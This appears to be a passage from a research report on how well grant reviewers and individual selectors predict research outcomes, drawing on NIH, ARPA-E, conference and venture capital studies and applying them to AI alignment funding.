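It is unclear whether any alignment funder has scored its selectors this way. Open Philanthropy's published forecasting results compare investigators' predictions with events, not with colleagues' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's impact futures come closer, but they mostly reward simple agreement with a panel, which Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid. Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a language model's answer by how much that answer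 helps another model predict a third model's answers.

A funder could run a trial for little more than the cost of some extra reviews. The Alignment Project's first round had enough applications for such a trial, which would have required several reviewers to rate the same applications and predict each other's ratings. The funder could keep the reviewers' scores private and check a few years later whether those who scored well had also favoured the funded projects that turned out best.

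## Scientific grant panels: how well scores predict results

An alignment funder that started scoring its reviewers today would have to wait years to learn whether the high-scoring ones had chosen well. Large science funders have kept panel scores for decades, so researchers can already compare those scores with what the grants produced. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

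### From proposal to percentile

The NIH's standard grant, the R01, usually pays for a single project lasting up to five years. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe how a panel of specialists scores the applications. Three members read each application closely and give it preliminary scores. The panel then meets to discuss roughly the better half, and every eligible member scores those. The NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, the share of the panel's applications that scored at least as well, so lower percentiles are better.

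An NIH institute then funds proposals roughly in order of percentile until its money runs out, at a cut-off called the payline. In 2007 and 2008 the NIH funded 17 percent of 39,337 new R01 applications. About 15 percent of the awards went to proposals that institute staff had moved ahead of better-scoring ones.

Researchers test the scores by counting the publications that acknowledge each grant, the citations to those publications and the patents that refer to them. These are proxy outcomes. A panel could do well on them by favouring applicants from famous universities without reading the proposals, so a good test has to compare applicants with similar records.

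### One data set, two conclusions

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of whether panel scores predicted the results of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, citations, career stage, previous NIH grants and institution. They were therefore testing whether the scores helped predict results beyond what the applicants' CVs could predict, which is close to comparing the panels' judgment with a rule that selects applicants by track record.

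Their model assumes that each extra percentile point changes expected citations by the same proportion. The estimated coefficient was −0.0158, so a score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse went with a change in citations of

exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) − 1 = −14.8%.

| Outcome | Change when the score is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Publications | −7% |
| Citations | −15% |
| Publications in the most-cited 5% | −16% |
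| Publications in the most-cited 1% | −19% |
| Publications in the most-cited 0.1% | −22% |
| Patents | −14% |

The scores were most informative about the most successful papers, which is encouraging if outcomes are heavy-tailed, but they did not help screen out papers that hardly anyone cited. Adjusting for the applicants' records reduced the figure for citations only from about 20 to 15 percent, so the panels seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves. Some of the remaining association could still come from factors missing from the data, such as an applicant's reputation among specialists.

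Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations.

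They also divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half and calculated the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, the area is the probability that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half, with ties counted as 0.5. The NIH percentiles got 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

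*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer et al., 2015) found even less predictive power in 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The researchers tested whether a grant's percentile score predicted top-decile articles, meaning those with more citations than 90 percent of similar articles from the same year. The area under the curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more of these articles, but they also had larger budgets, and the association disappeared when the researchers counted articles per million dollars. The figure per dollar probably matters more to a funder with a fixed budget.

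Yet 22 percent of the articles from these grants were in the top decile, more than twice the share expected by chance. The grants did well as a group, even though their percentiles barely predicted which would do best. The panels may deserve some of the credit, but so may the applicants, who were probably better than average before any panel saw them.

The two analyses of the large data set are more compatible than they sound. Fang and colleagues estimate that each one-point improvement in percentile went with 9.6 more citations, so a grant at the 10th percentile would receive about 96 more than one at the 20th. This is a large difference, since the average grant in the full data set received 291. But grants with the same percentile varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 600 citations. A funder that makes thousands of grants can gain a lot from even a modest difference in averages,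 although scores are almost useless for predicting whether a particular grant will succeed.

Both figures are approximate. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award, and they point out that citations became more common as paylines became stricter, which would make good scores look more predictive than they were. Mixing fields and years also adds noise, which makes scores look less predictive. Li and Agha avoid both problems by comparing grants within the same panel and year, so their estimate is the better guide to whether panels add any information, though Fang and colleagues' result is more useful for judging how much anyone can infer from a single grant.

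### A stronger correlation from a smaller funder

Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied an unnamed biomedical programme that funded 227 of the 2,063 applications it received between 1999 and 2006. Scores explained 44 percent of the variation in citations, which they called a moderate correlation.

The 44 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the 1 percent figure because it describes averages. The researchers sorted grants with identical scores into 21 groups and compared the groups' average citations, which cancels out much of the luck in individual projects. If each group had contained about 11 grants, 44 percent for the averages would correspond to roughly 7 percent for single grants. The scores may still have been more informative than the NIH's, perhaps because the programme recruited new reviewers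 each year to suit the applications.

Gallo and colleagues also removed one grant with a very good score and an exceptionally high number of citations, because it could have created a false trend. This is a normal statistical precaution, but it is awkward here because 30 percent of the grants produced 89 percent of the citations. A hits-based funder would most want to know whether the panel had recognised that grant. Its score suggests that the panel did, although a single case could have been luck.

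*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reviewed 105 papers on how funders assess proposals and concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor" of later performance. Several of the studies found no association between scores and citations, and two found a weak one. The review also reports the view that reviewers can usually identify the best 20 to 30 percent of applications but not the best 10 percent. The evidence was thin for such a widely used system. Only 69 of the 105 papers were empirical, and Guthrie and colleagues put just one in their highest category for quality.

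### Why the best proposals are the hardest test

Nearly all of these studies include only funded grants, which limits the range of scores they can compare, a problem called range restriction. If a panel ranks 12 proposals and can fund four, a study of funded grants covers only those four.

| Panel's ranking | Value of each proposal, in order | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th (funded) | 8, 6, 6, 8 | 7 |
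| 5th to 8th | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 9th to 12th | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 |

The panel funded the four most valuable proposals, worth 28 in total, while four drawn at random would be worth 16 on average. Across all 12 proposals, the correlation between a better ranking and higher value is 0.88. Among the four funded proposals it is exactly zero, so a researcher who saw only those would conclude that the rankings were useless.

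Real panels are less accurate, but their scores also correlate less with value among funded projects than among all applicants. Suppose scores and value both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. If the funder supports the top-scoring 17 percent, the correlation among funded projects will be only about 0.25. Lindner and Nakamura give a real example from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who developed a test to predict which applicants would complete pilot training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13 percent.

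A weak correlation among funded grants therefore does not settle whether panels can tell good proposals from bad. Fang and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.09 among grants in the top 20 percentiles. Correcting for the restricted range gives roughly 0.19 for all applicants, which is still low. A panel that accurate would pick proposals about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the average application. The 0.19 is a crude estimate, because citations do not follow a bell curve and the correction assumes scores are equally informative across the whole range. If panels are much better at spotting serious flaws than at ranking strong proposals, as many researchers believe, 0.19 is an underestimate.

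Lindner and Nakamura, who worked for the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's peer review, argue that studies of funded grants cannot validly test how well scores predict results. Institute staff fund some proposals that miss the payline because they see something special in them, so these grants do not represent others with similar scores. Li and Agha found that the few funded grants with percentiles above 50 did better than their scores suggested. Staff also negotiate changes after the review, cutting budgets and correcting weak designs, so the score applies to the original proposal rather than the project that was carried out. These changes are largest for the proposals with the worst scores.

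Some argue that a proper test of whether scores predict results would fund projects at random from the whole range of scores. Without one, researchers can compare how much funded and rejected applicants publish, but the money may help people publish more. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that a standard NIH grant leads to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. If the effect is that small, it would not distort such comparisons much.

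Some comparisons are also unfair to panels. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the best rejected applicants, equal in number to the winners, had more citation impact than the winners. If the researchers chose the best by citations, they gave the rejected group the benefit of hindsight. With several times as many rejected applicants as winners, the most-cited rejected applicants would often beat the winners' average even if the panel had chosen quite well.

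Conference papers offer a cleaner test, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later received more citations than rejected papers in general, so reviewers' scores predicted citations even below the cut-off, where grant studies usually have no data. But judging a finished paper is probably easier than judging a plan, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers.

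### The 2009 stimulus

In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The institutes used some of it to fund proposals that had scored well but missed the funding cutoff. This let researchers see what these projects achieved once funded.

Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared the two groups at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The citation impact measure in the last row adjusts for subject, article type and year.

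| | Met the payline | Funded only by the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Publications by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Publications per grant | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

Per dollar, the projects below the payline did as well as those above it, but this is weak evidence that the panel's ranking added nothing near the payline. The stimulus grants were smaller, and the first dollars a laboratory receives may produce more than later ones. If so, weaker projects could match stronger ones per dollar because each received less. Results within each group also varied so widely that the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percent.

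Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, found such a difference in a larger sample from across the NIH, with 2,790 stimulus projects and 9,866 regular ones. They divided the citations of each project's most-cited publication by the project's cost, and the stimulus projects did 13.8 percent worse on this measure. The stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent of the sample, but no more likely to produce nothing. As in Li and Agha's data, the panels seem to have been better at recognising potential successes than at avoiding failures.

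Most of the gap disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for features of each project, including team size and the grants the team's members and institution had recently received. A simple rule based on such features might have chosen projects about as well as the NIH did. However, Park and colleagues measured team size by counting the people listed as authors on the resulting publications. A successful project will tend to have more publications and therefore more authors, so the adjustment may have removed part of the difference they wanted to explain.

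Both studies test the NIH's choice of funding cutoff more than its panels' ability to judge proposals. The stimulus projects had already received good scores, and institute staff chose which of them to fund. Nobody funded a random sample of the proposals that panels had ranked near the bottom.

### Would another panel have chosen the same projects?

Even without outcomes, a funder can check whether different reviewers agree. In Australia, Graves and colleagues used the variation among panel members' scores to simulate funding decisions with other reviewers. Wang reports that 59 percent of the 620 funded grants would have missed out in some of the simulations. Only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time. An earlier study found that the top-ranked proposal in one competition would have missed the cut-off between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which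 two reviewers assessed it.

The cause is low agreement between individual reviewers. Guthrie and colleagues cite several studies in which the correlation between two reviewers' scores was about 0.2, though one found 0.8. Averaging scores across reviewers improves agreement. If the correlation between single reviewers is 0.2, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups will be about 0.43 for groups of three and 0.71 for groups of ten. Low agreement also limits how well scores can predict results. If reviewers' errors are independent, average scores from groups of three cannot have a correlation above about 0.65 (the square root of 0.43) with any later outcome, even a perfectly measured one.

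Whole panels appear to agree more often, but the usual figures include agreement that would occur by chance. Guthrie and colleagues report studies in which two panels made the same decision on 65 to 83 percent of proposals. If each panel funded a fifth of the proposals at random, they would agree on 68 percent (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly about which ones to reject. A more informative measure is the share of one panel's winners that the other would also have funded.

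*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, put 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences through two separate selection processes in 2024. In one, the foundation's staff made a shortlist and a panel of eight chose 11 proposals. In the other, the applicants reviewed each other's proposals, with about ten reviews for each, and chose ten. Only three proposals won in both. Two random selections would have shared about 0.8 proposals on average, and three or more only 3 percent of the time, so the two processes agreed more than chance would predict but still chose mostly different proposals.

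Even the applicants' own choices were unstable. When Butters and colleagues drew new samples from the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners won again. Differences in how harshly reviewers marked explained 20 percent of the variation in scores, while differences between the proposals explained 9 percent. The trial also compared two different kinds of process, and the foundation's staff had removed some of the applicants' favourites before the panel saw them, so two similar panels might have agreed more.

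Discussion doesn't reliably improve a panel's scores. Wang cites work by Pier and colleagues on panels modelled on the NIH's, in which discussion brought the scores of members of the same panel closer together but pushed different panels further apart. A panel that reaches consensus after a long meeting may therefore feel more certain without being more accurate. Finnish researchers had two randomly formed panels score the same 65 proposals, and the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, two committees judged the same papers, and reviewers' scores varied substantially.

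How much harm disagreement between panels does depends on how much the proposals differ in value. If 30 proposals are about equally good and a funder can afford ten, two excellent panels may choose quite different sets without losing anything. But if one of the 30 will produce most of the value, a panel that misses it half the time does serious harm. Inconsistency is a problem for an evaluator in both cases, because much of a panel's success or failure in a single round will depend on who happened to be on it.

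### Applying the evidence to alignment

The NIH studies could detect weak associations only because they had so many grants. A study needs about 1,000 grants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09 between scores and results. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round. A study of those 60 would have the same chance only if the correlation were around 0.35, and it would need more projects if a few successes dominated the outcomes. A null result would therefore provide almost no evidence about how well the reviewers' scores predict results.

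Scores may also mean less where grantmakers help to design the projects, as they often do at Coefficient Giving. Measuring the outcome is a more serious problem, because citations are a doubtful measure even in medicine. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to support an argument, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant results that are small or negative. Relying on citations can therefore reward exaggerated findings. Schweiger and colleagues make the milder point that citations measure only one aspect of quality, influence on other researchers, and measure that imperfectly.

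The gap between citations and value could be wider in alignment than in biomedicine. A method that makes models more useful to customers may attract thousands of citations from people with no interest in safety. A company that abandons an unsafe plan because of a negative result may never publish the result, and few people may cite it if it does. Some alignment research appears first on forums, where citation databases are likely to miss it. Biomedical researchers can hope to trace some grants to treatments and longer lives, though Li and Agha found this too difficult to attempt. Alignment researchers do not agree on which outcomes they would trace grants to.

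The researchers who cite a paper also come from much the same community as the reviewers, so both groups can make the same mistake, as judges can under peer prediction. Scores and citations would then agree closely even if both were poor guides to value. The same could happen in medicine, but there researchers will eventually discover the mistake when a treatment fails in patients.

An evaluator could reduce some of these problems by using several measures of success that would be wrong for different reasons, such as whether other teams reproduced a result, whether a developer adopted it and whether it still held on a more capable model. The machine learning conference in Wang's study publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Someone could check these outcomes for the alignment papers among them to find out whether reviewers had recognized merit that citation counts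 don't reflect.

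## Individual discretion compared with panel averages and lotteries

When reviewers disagree, a funder can average their scores and hope the errors cancel out, or it can trust one person's judgment over the rest. Alignment funders lean towards trusting individuals. Coefficient Giving needs only two people to approve a typical grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software is designed to give an enthusiastic minority more influence than an average would. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Gleave wondered whether to fund anything that at least one manager was excited about.

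Giving individuals discretion only makes sense if some people choose better than a panel's average. Donors also need to know who those people are, so the same people have to choose better repeatedly.

### Golden tickets

Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think. This guarantee is called a golden ticket, and the US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of it. Supporters argue that averaging favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one reviewer rightly loves. In part of one Swiss funding call, 22 percent of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who had rated them above the funding line and so might have used a golden ticket on them.

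Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on the 10,625 rejected papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places, and measured success by each paper's citation percentile among all papers submitted in the same year, based on about two years of citations.

The table compares four ways of filling the extra places with a lottery among the rejected papers. The number of extra places is 10 percent of the number of papers accepted that year.

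| Rule | Papers it prefers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Best average score | 6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) |
| Highest score | Best single score | 5.61 (3.59 to 8.47) |
| Score variance | Most disagreement | 1.91 (−0.26 to 4.29) |
| Minority support | One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.12 (−3.58 to 1.02) |

The minority support rule is the one meant to imitate a golden ticket. It uses the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for the panel mean and the number of reviewers. It would probably rank a paper with scores of 8, 4, 3 and 3 (a gap of 4) above one with 6, 5, 5 and 5 (a gap of 1), although the first paper's average is lower (4.5 against 5.25).

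The panel mean beat minority support by 7.75 percentile points (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Minority support did no better than a lottery. Wang also tested whether minority support and the lottery were equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than five percentile points. The test showed equivalence at the 10 percent budget but not with half as many places, where the estimate was less precise. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which weakens the test a little.

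The highest single score did nearly as well as the panel mean, but this gives little support to golden tickets. Papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages, and the advantage of a high top score disappeared once Wang adjusted for this. Wang then paired papers that had the same average, year and number of reviewers, but where only one had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. Across 698 pairs, having such a reviewer made a difference of only 0.17 percentile points (−2.60 to 2.76).

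One likely explanation is that many lone enthusiasts are generous markers. The conference's website gives reviewers a new alias for every paper, so Wang could not correct for this or test whether a few reviewers are consistently right when they disagree with their colleagues. The study shows that enthusiasm from an arbitrary reviewer is worth little, but a donor who gives Ines a budget is relying on her judgment in particular. Reviewers with only one real ticket might also save it for a proposal they have special knowledge of, and their scores would not reveal this.

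Wang could not verify the later citations of 30.2 percent of the papers. The ranking of the two rules stayed the same under three assumptions about those papers, such as giving them all the lowest percentile. It could still be wrong if they were mostly papers that a lone supporter had been right about.

A more serious limit for a hits-based funder is that Wang compared average percentiles, which barely change when a rule finds a breakthrough. Suppose one paper in 50 chosen by a rule transforms the field, where a lottery would have picked an ordinary paper at the 50th percentile. That raises the rule's average by only one percentile point (50 ÷ 50), well within the margin that Wang treats as equivalent to a lottery. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on lone enthusiasts to find solid work, but weak evidence about whether they find the rare projects that golden tickets are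 supposed to rescue.

The earlier study *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined the same 227 funded biomedical projects as Gallo and colleagues. According to Wang, it found no link between disagreement and citations. But most proposals that only one reviewer loved will have missed the funding cut-off, so the sample probably contained few of them.

### Why averages are hard to beat

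A single reviewer's score is very noisy. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.36 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper at ICLR in 2023. If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation with the verdict of a very large panel would be about 0.60 for one reviewer, 0.83 for the average of four and 0.90 for the average of eight, so most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers.

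At the UK's National Institute for Health Research, reviewers' average scores predicted the boards' funding decisions better than individual scores did. *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications* (Sorrell, Mcardle and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,561 reviews of 280 applications. The area under the curve for predicting whether an application would be funded was 0.75 for average scores and 0.62 for individual scores, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers found no substantial improvement beyond four reviewers, although the estimates for each number of reviewers were very imprecise.

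However, the boards saw the reviewers' scores before deciding, so the study measures how much reviewers agreed with or influenced the boards. It does not show that averages are better at finding valuable research. Averaging also cannot remove errors that all the reviewers share.

### Programme directors who override reviewers

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) gives individuals much more power than a golden ticket does. Its programme directors are technical experts who each design a programme around a goal such as cheaper batteries. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director decides which to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) notes that the law gives directors this discretion instead of requiring them to follow reviewers' scores.

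Because the agency kept the scores, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) could compare the directors' choices with a selection based on panel averages. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which directors selected 31 percent. For each programme, the researchers checked whether each proposal the director selected would also have made a list of the same length based on average scores. In the battery programme, the director selected 9 of 74 proposals, so the comparison list was the nine with the highest averages.

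Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent would not have made a list chosen by reviewers' scores. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been around 69 percent, so they agreed with reviewers somewhat more than chance would predict. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer had given a high score. A proposal that one of three reviewers called "creative" was also about 13 percentage points more likely to be funded than another with the same average score.

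The projects that directors chose despite low average scores did about as well as the others in producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. This is some evidence in the directors' favour, because these projects should have done worse if the scores were informative and the directors added nothing. But the scores may have been uninformative, in which case a lottery would have done just as well. The study could also have missed a large difference, since the projects with low scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely.

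Goldstein and Kearney also could not see how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have performed, which a proper comparison with the panel average requires. They measured outcomes at most six years after a project began, while the agency hopes for changes to the energy system that will take decades. One of the two disclosed being an investor at a firm that backs some companies the agency has funded.

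Directors also manage the projects they choose. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff frequently changed projects' budgets and timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. A director who chooses badly but quickly stops failing projects could still have a respectable record. So could a grantmaker who chooses badly but spends a lot of time helping grantees.

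In interviews, some directors described balancing safe and risky projects, while others preferred high risk throughout. Goldstein and Kearney would have needed many more decisions from each director to measure these differences. The 1,216 proposals came from 33 programmes, with about 11 proposals selected per programme.

ARPA-E might not want to rank its directors. It hires them for three-year terms, which the law allows it to renew, partly so that they have no career reason to build a track record through safe choices. A donor who scores selectors would bring back the incentive to make safe choices, especially if the scores count modest successes and failures equally.

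### Are some reviewers better judges than others?

The evidence that good researchers make good selectors is poor. At a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience, all the reviewers had also submitted work. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested whether reviewers whose own submissions scored higher also gave reviews closer to the average verdict on other people's submissions. Among 539 reviewers, the correlation was −0.023, which is practically zero. The reviewers who matched the average most closely had received middling scores for their own work.

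Accuracy seemed to be a somewhat stable trait. Reviewers who were close to the average verdict on some submissions were also closer on others that the researchers had held back for testing. Giving these reviewers more weight reduced the average squared error in estimating a submission's score from 0.055 to 0.046, about 16 percent.

But the average verdict came from the other reviewers, so someone who correctly disagreed with everyone would have counted as a bad reviewer. Peer prediction has the same weakness when judges rely on the same wrong cue. The reviewers also judged short abstracts, which probably gave specialists less chance to show what they knew.

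In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) compared reviewers' judgments with later results. They studied 72 reviewers and 5,769 proposals at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research. They measured expertise by using a language model to compare each proposal's text with the reviewer's earlier publications, so the same reviewer could count as an expert on a proposal about diabetes and a non-expert on one about brain disorders.

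Scores from experts, but not from non-experts, predicted how funded projects turned out. Projects that an expert had scored one fifth of the scale lower typically received 63 percent fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions than others, but their scores did not predict results any better.

Experts were also the most prone to misplaced enthusiasm. Their low scores were generally accurate, but they often gave their highest scores to projects that did much less well. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether the experts had an inflated view of their own field or were deliberately promoting it. Either would be a reason to be careful with golden tickets, which depend only on enthusiasm.

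These results depend on a statistical correction for the missing outcomes of rejected proposals. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win funding but is otherwise unrelated to how the projects turn out. This assumption is plausible but can't be fully checked. The analysis also compares each reviewer's scores across proposals, so it shows mainly that the same person judges better in some subjects than in others. If the same is true in alignment research, Tom's good record on interpretability grants would be weak evidence about his judgment of theoretical work.

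Conferences could measure individual reviewers over time. Sankaralingam (2025), in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review*, proposes that senior researchers stake tokens on published papers, and that their future influence depend on how those papers do after three years. In simulations, letting reviewers choose where to stake their tokens, and stake more when they were confident, raised the share of high-impact papers found from 28 percent to more than 85 percent. But the programmer set the simulated reviewers' skill, so this result cannot show that real reviewers have it.

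### Venture investors who keep succeeding

Venture capital has much longer records. Investors back young companies, most of which fail, and learn within about a decade which ones succeeded. Earlier studies found that venture firms that do well tend to keep doing well, with a correlation of nearly 0.7 between the returns of a firm's consecutive funds. Mutual funds, which buy shares on public markets, show almost no such persistence.

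Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, tried to find out why. They studied 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to a summary by the business school IESE (2019). About 20 percent of the investments were in companies that eventually went public, usually the most profitable outcome for investors. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the success rate of the firm's later investments was about 1.6 percentage points higher.

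About half of this came from investing in the right industry, region and stage of company at the right time. When Nanda and colleagues compared only investments of the same kind, each early success predicted an increase of about 0.8 points. This increase also faded, and there was little sign of it after a firm's 60th company.

They then tested whether the remaining advantage came from skill at picking companies. They replaced each firm's early success with that of other firms that had made the same kinds of investment in the same years. The other firms' results predicted the first firm's later success just as well, though they cannot reflect its skill at picking companies. Firms with early successes were also no better than others at choosing new industries and regions to enter.

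After an early success, firms could get into different investments. They invested alongside more partners and in later rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining advantage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success, even if it is partly luck, gives a firm a reputation that attracts better opportunities, because founders and other investors want to work with well-known firms.

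This does not rule out skill. The study looked at firms, and earlier work it cites by Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found large and persistent differences between individual partners within firms, though without separating skill from access. The study also left out decisions about when to stop backing a company, which many investors consider one of the most important parts of the job.

The same thing could easily happen in alignment. If one of Mara's first grants goes to a group that becomes famous, strong applicants will approach her first and other funders will tell her about promising projects. Her record may then keep improving even if her judgment is ordinary. An investor would still be happy to give her money, because better access means better returns. A charitable donor has less reason to, because the strong applicants would probably have found money elsewhere, so her better access would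 add little to the amount of good research that gets done.

### Partial lotteries

To tell a selector's good judgment from better access to proposals, an evaluator needs selectors to choose from the same proposals, and a fair group to compare their choices with. A partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, can provide both. The Health Research Council of New Zealand allocates one of its schemes this way, and Wang cites a survey in which its applicants favoured random allocation by roughly two to one. Scientists in another survey rejected pure lotteries but accepted lotteries among proposals already screened by peer review.

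Researchers have proposed a narrower lottery, in which the Swiss National Science Foundation would draw lots only among proposals near the funding line. Scores there are too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off, so a draw loses little accuracy. The best proposals would be funded without a draw, which matters if one of them may be worth more than all the others combined.

The Alignment Project could have done something similar in its first round, when it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. It could have funded the best 40 outright and drawn lots among the next 40 for the other 20 places. Only luck would separate the 20 winners from the 20 losers, so comparing the two groups later would show what difference the money made.

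The same draw could test a selector. Before it takes place, Ines lists the 20 proposals out of the 40 that she would fund. About ten of her favourites will win, along with about ten of the others, and her list has no effect on which ones do. If her funded favourites do better than the other winners, her judgment is a likely reason, although chance could explain much of the difference in a single draw. Several selectors could make lists for the same draw, and the funder would pay only for their time and a later assessment.

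Ines would have to stay away from the projects afterwards, since she might help her favourites more, and whoever assesses the results should not know which ones she chose. The test would also cover only close calls, because reviewers thought the 40 proposals were about equally good. Even an excellent selector might not do much better than chance among them. Ines might be much better at spotting the outstanding proposals that never entered the draw, or at encouraging people to write them.

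### How many grants a fair test needs

Suppose that 30 percent of the projects Ines prefers succeed, compared with 20 percent of the others. This would be an impressive difference, half as many successes again for the same money. The usual formula for the number of grants needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. With rates of 30 and 20 percent, this becomes

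n = (1.200 + 0.512)² / 0.01 ≈ 293.

The test therefore needs about 293 of Ines's favourites and 293 other projects, all of them funded. At 20 projects per draw, that would take 29 draws.

One person rarely makes close to 293 grants. An ARPA-E programme selects about 11 projects, the average venture fund in Nanda and colleagues' data backs about 18 companies, and Manifund's regrantors have made about 15 grants each. The last column of the table shows how long a selector making 15 grants a year would take to reach the required number.

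| Success rates to tell apart | Grants needed in each group | Years at 15 grants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 81 | 5 |
| 30% and 20% | 293 | 20 |
| 25% and 20% | 1,094 | 73 |
| 10% and 5% | 434 | 29 |

If two selectors each made 15 grants, one with a 20 percent success rate would have at least as many successes as one with a 30 percent rate about a third of the time. After 20 years there might be enough grants to tell them apart, but the field would have changed so much that the early grants would be weak evidence of a selector's current judgment.

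A funder can reduce these numbers somewhat. If it already knew from a very large lottery that 20 percent of comparable projects succeed, it would need only about 137 of Ines's grants to detect a success rate of 30 percent, and it could use the same lottery results to judge every other selector. It could also grade how successful each project was, which gives more information than a yes or no, although a few enormous successes would make the averages very noisy.

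Judging many selectors together is easier still. Thirty selectors with 20 grants each would provide 600 grants, enough to show whether selectors as a group beat a lottery by ten percentage points, if the comparison group were also large enough. This would be worth knowing, but a donor still would not know which of the thirty to trust.

Picking the person with the best record would not solve this. Suppose 20 selectors each make 15 grants and all have the same true success rate of 20 percent. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one will have six or more successes, a rate of at least 40 percent. A donor could guard against this by choosing the leader on one set of grants and checking that person's results on a second set, but this would require still more grants from each selector.

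## Predicting which research idea will work: experts and language models

A selector may need decades of grants to show good judgment, but many machine learning experiments finish within days or months. Papers often compare several methods on the same benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score. An evaluator can describe two of the methods to an expert without the results and ask which did better. About 194 questions give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60 percent of the time from someone guessing at random. At nine minutes a question, the average in one study, that takes about 30 hours. Everyone can answer the same questions, and they can't improve their record by helping a favourite project succeed.

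### Twenty-five experts and a trained model

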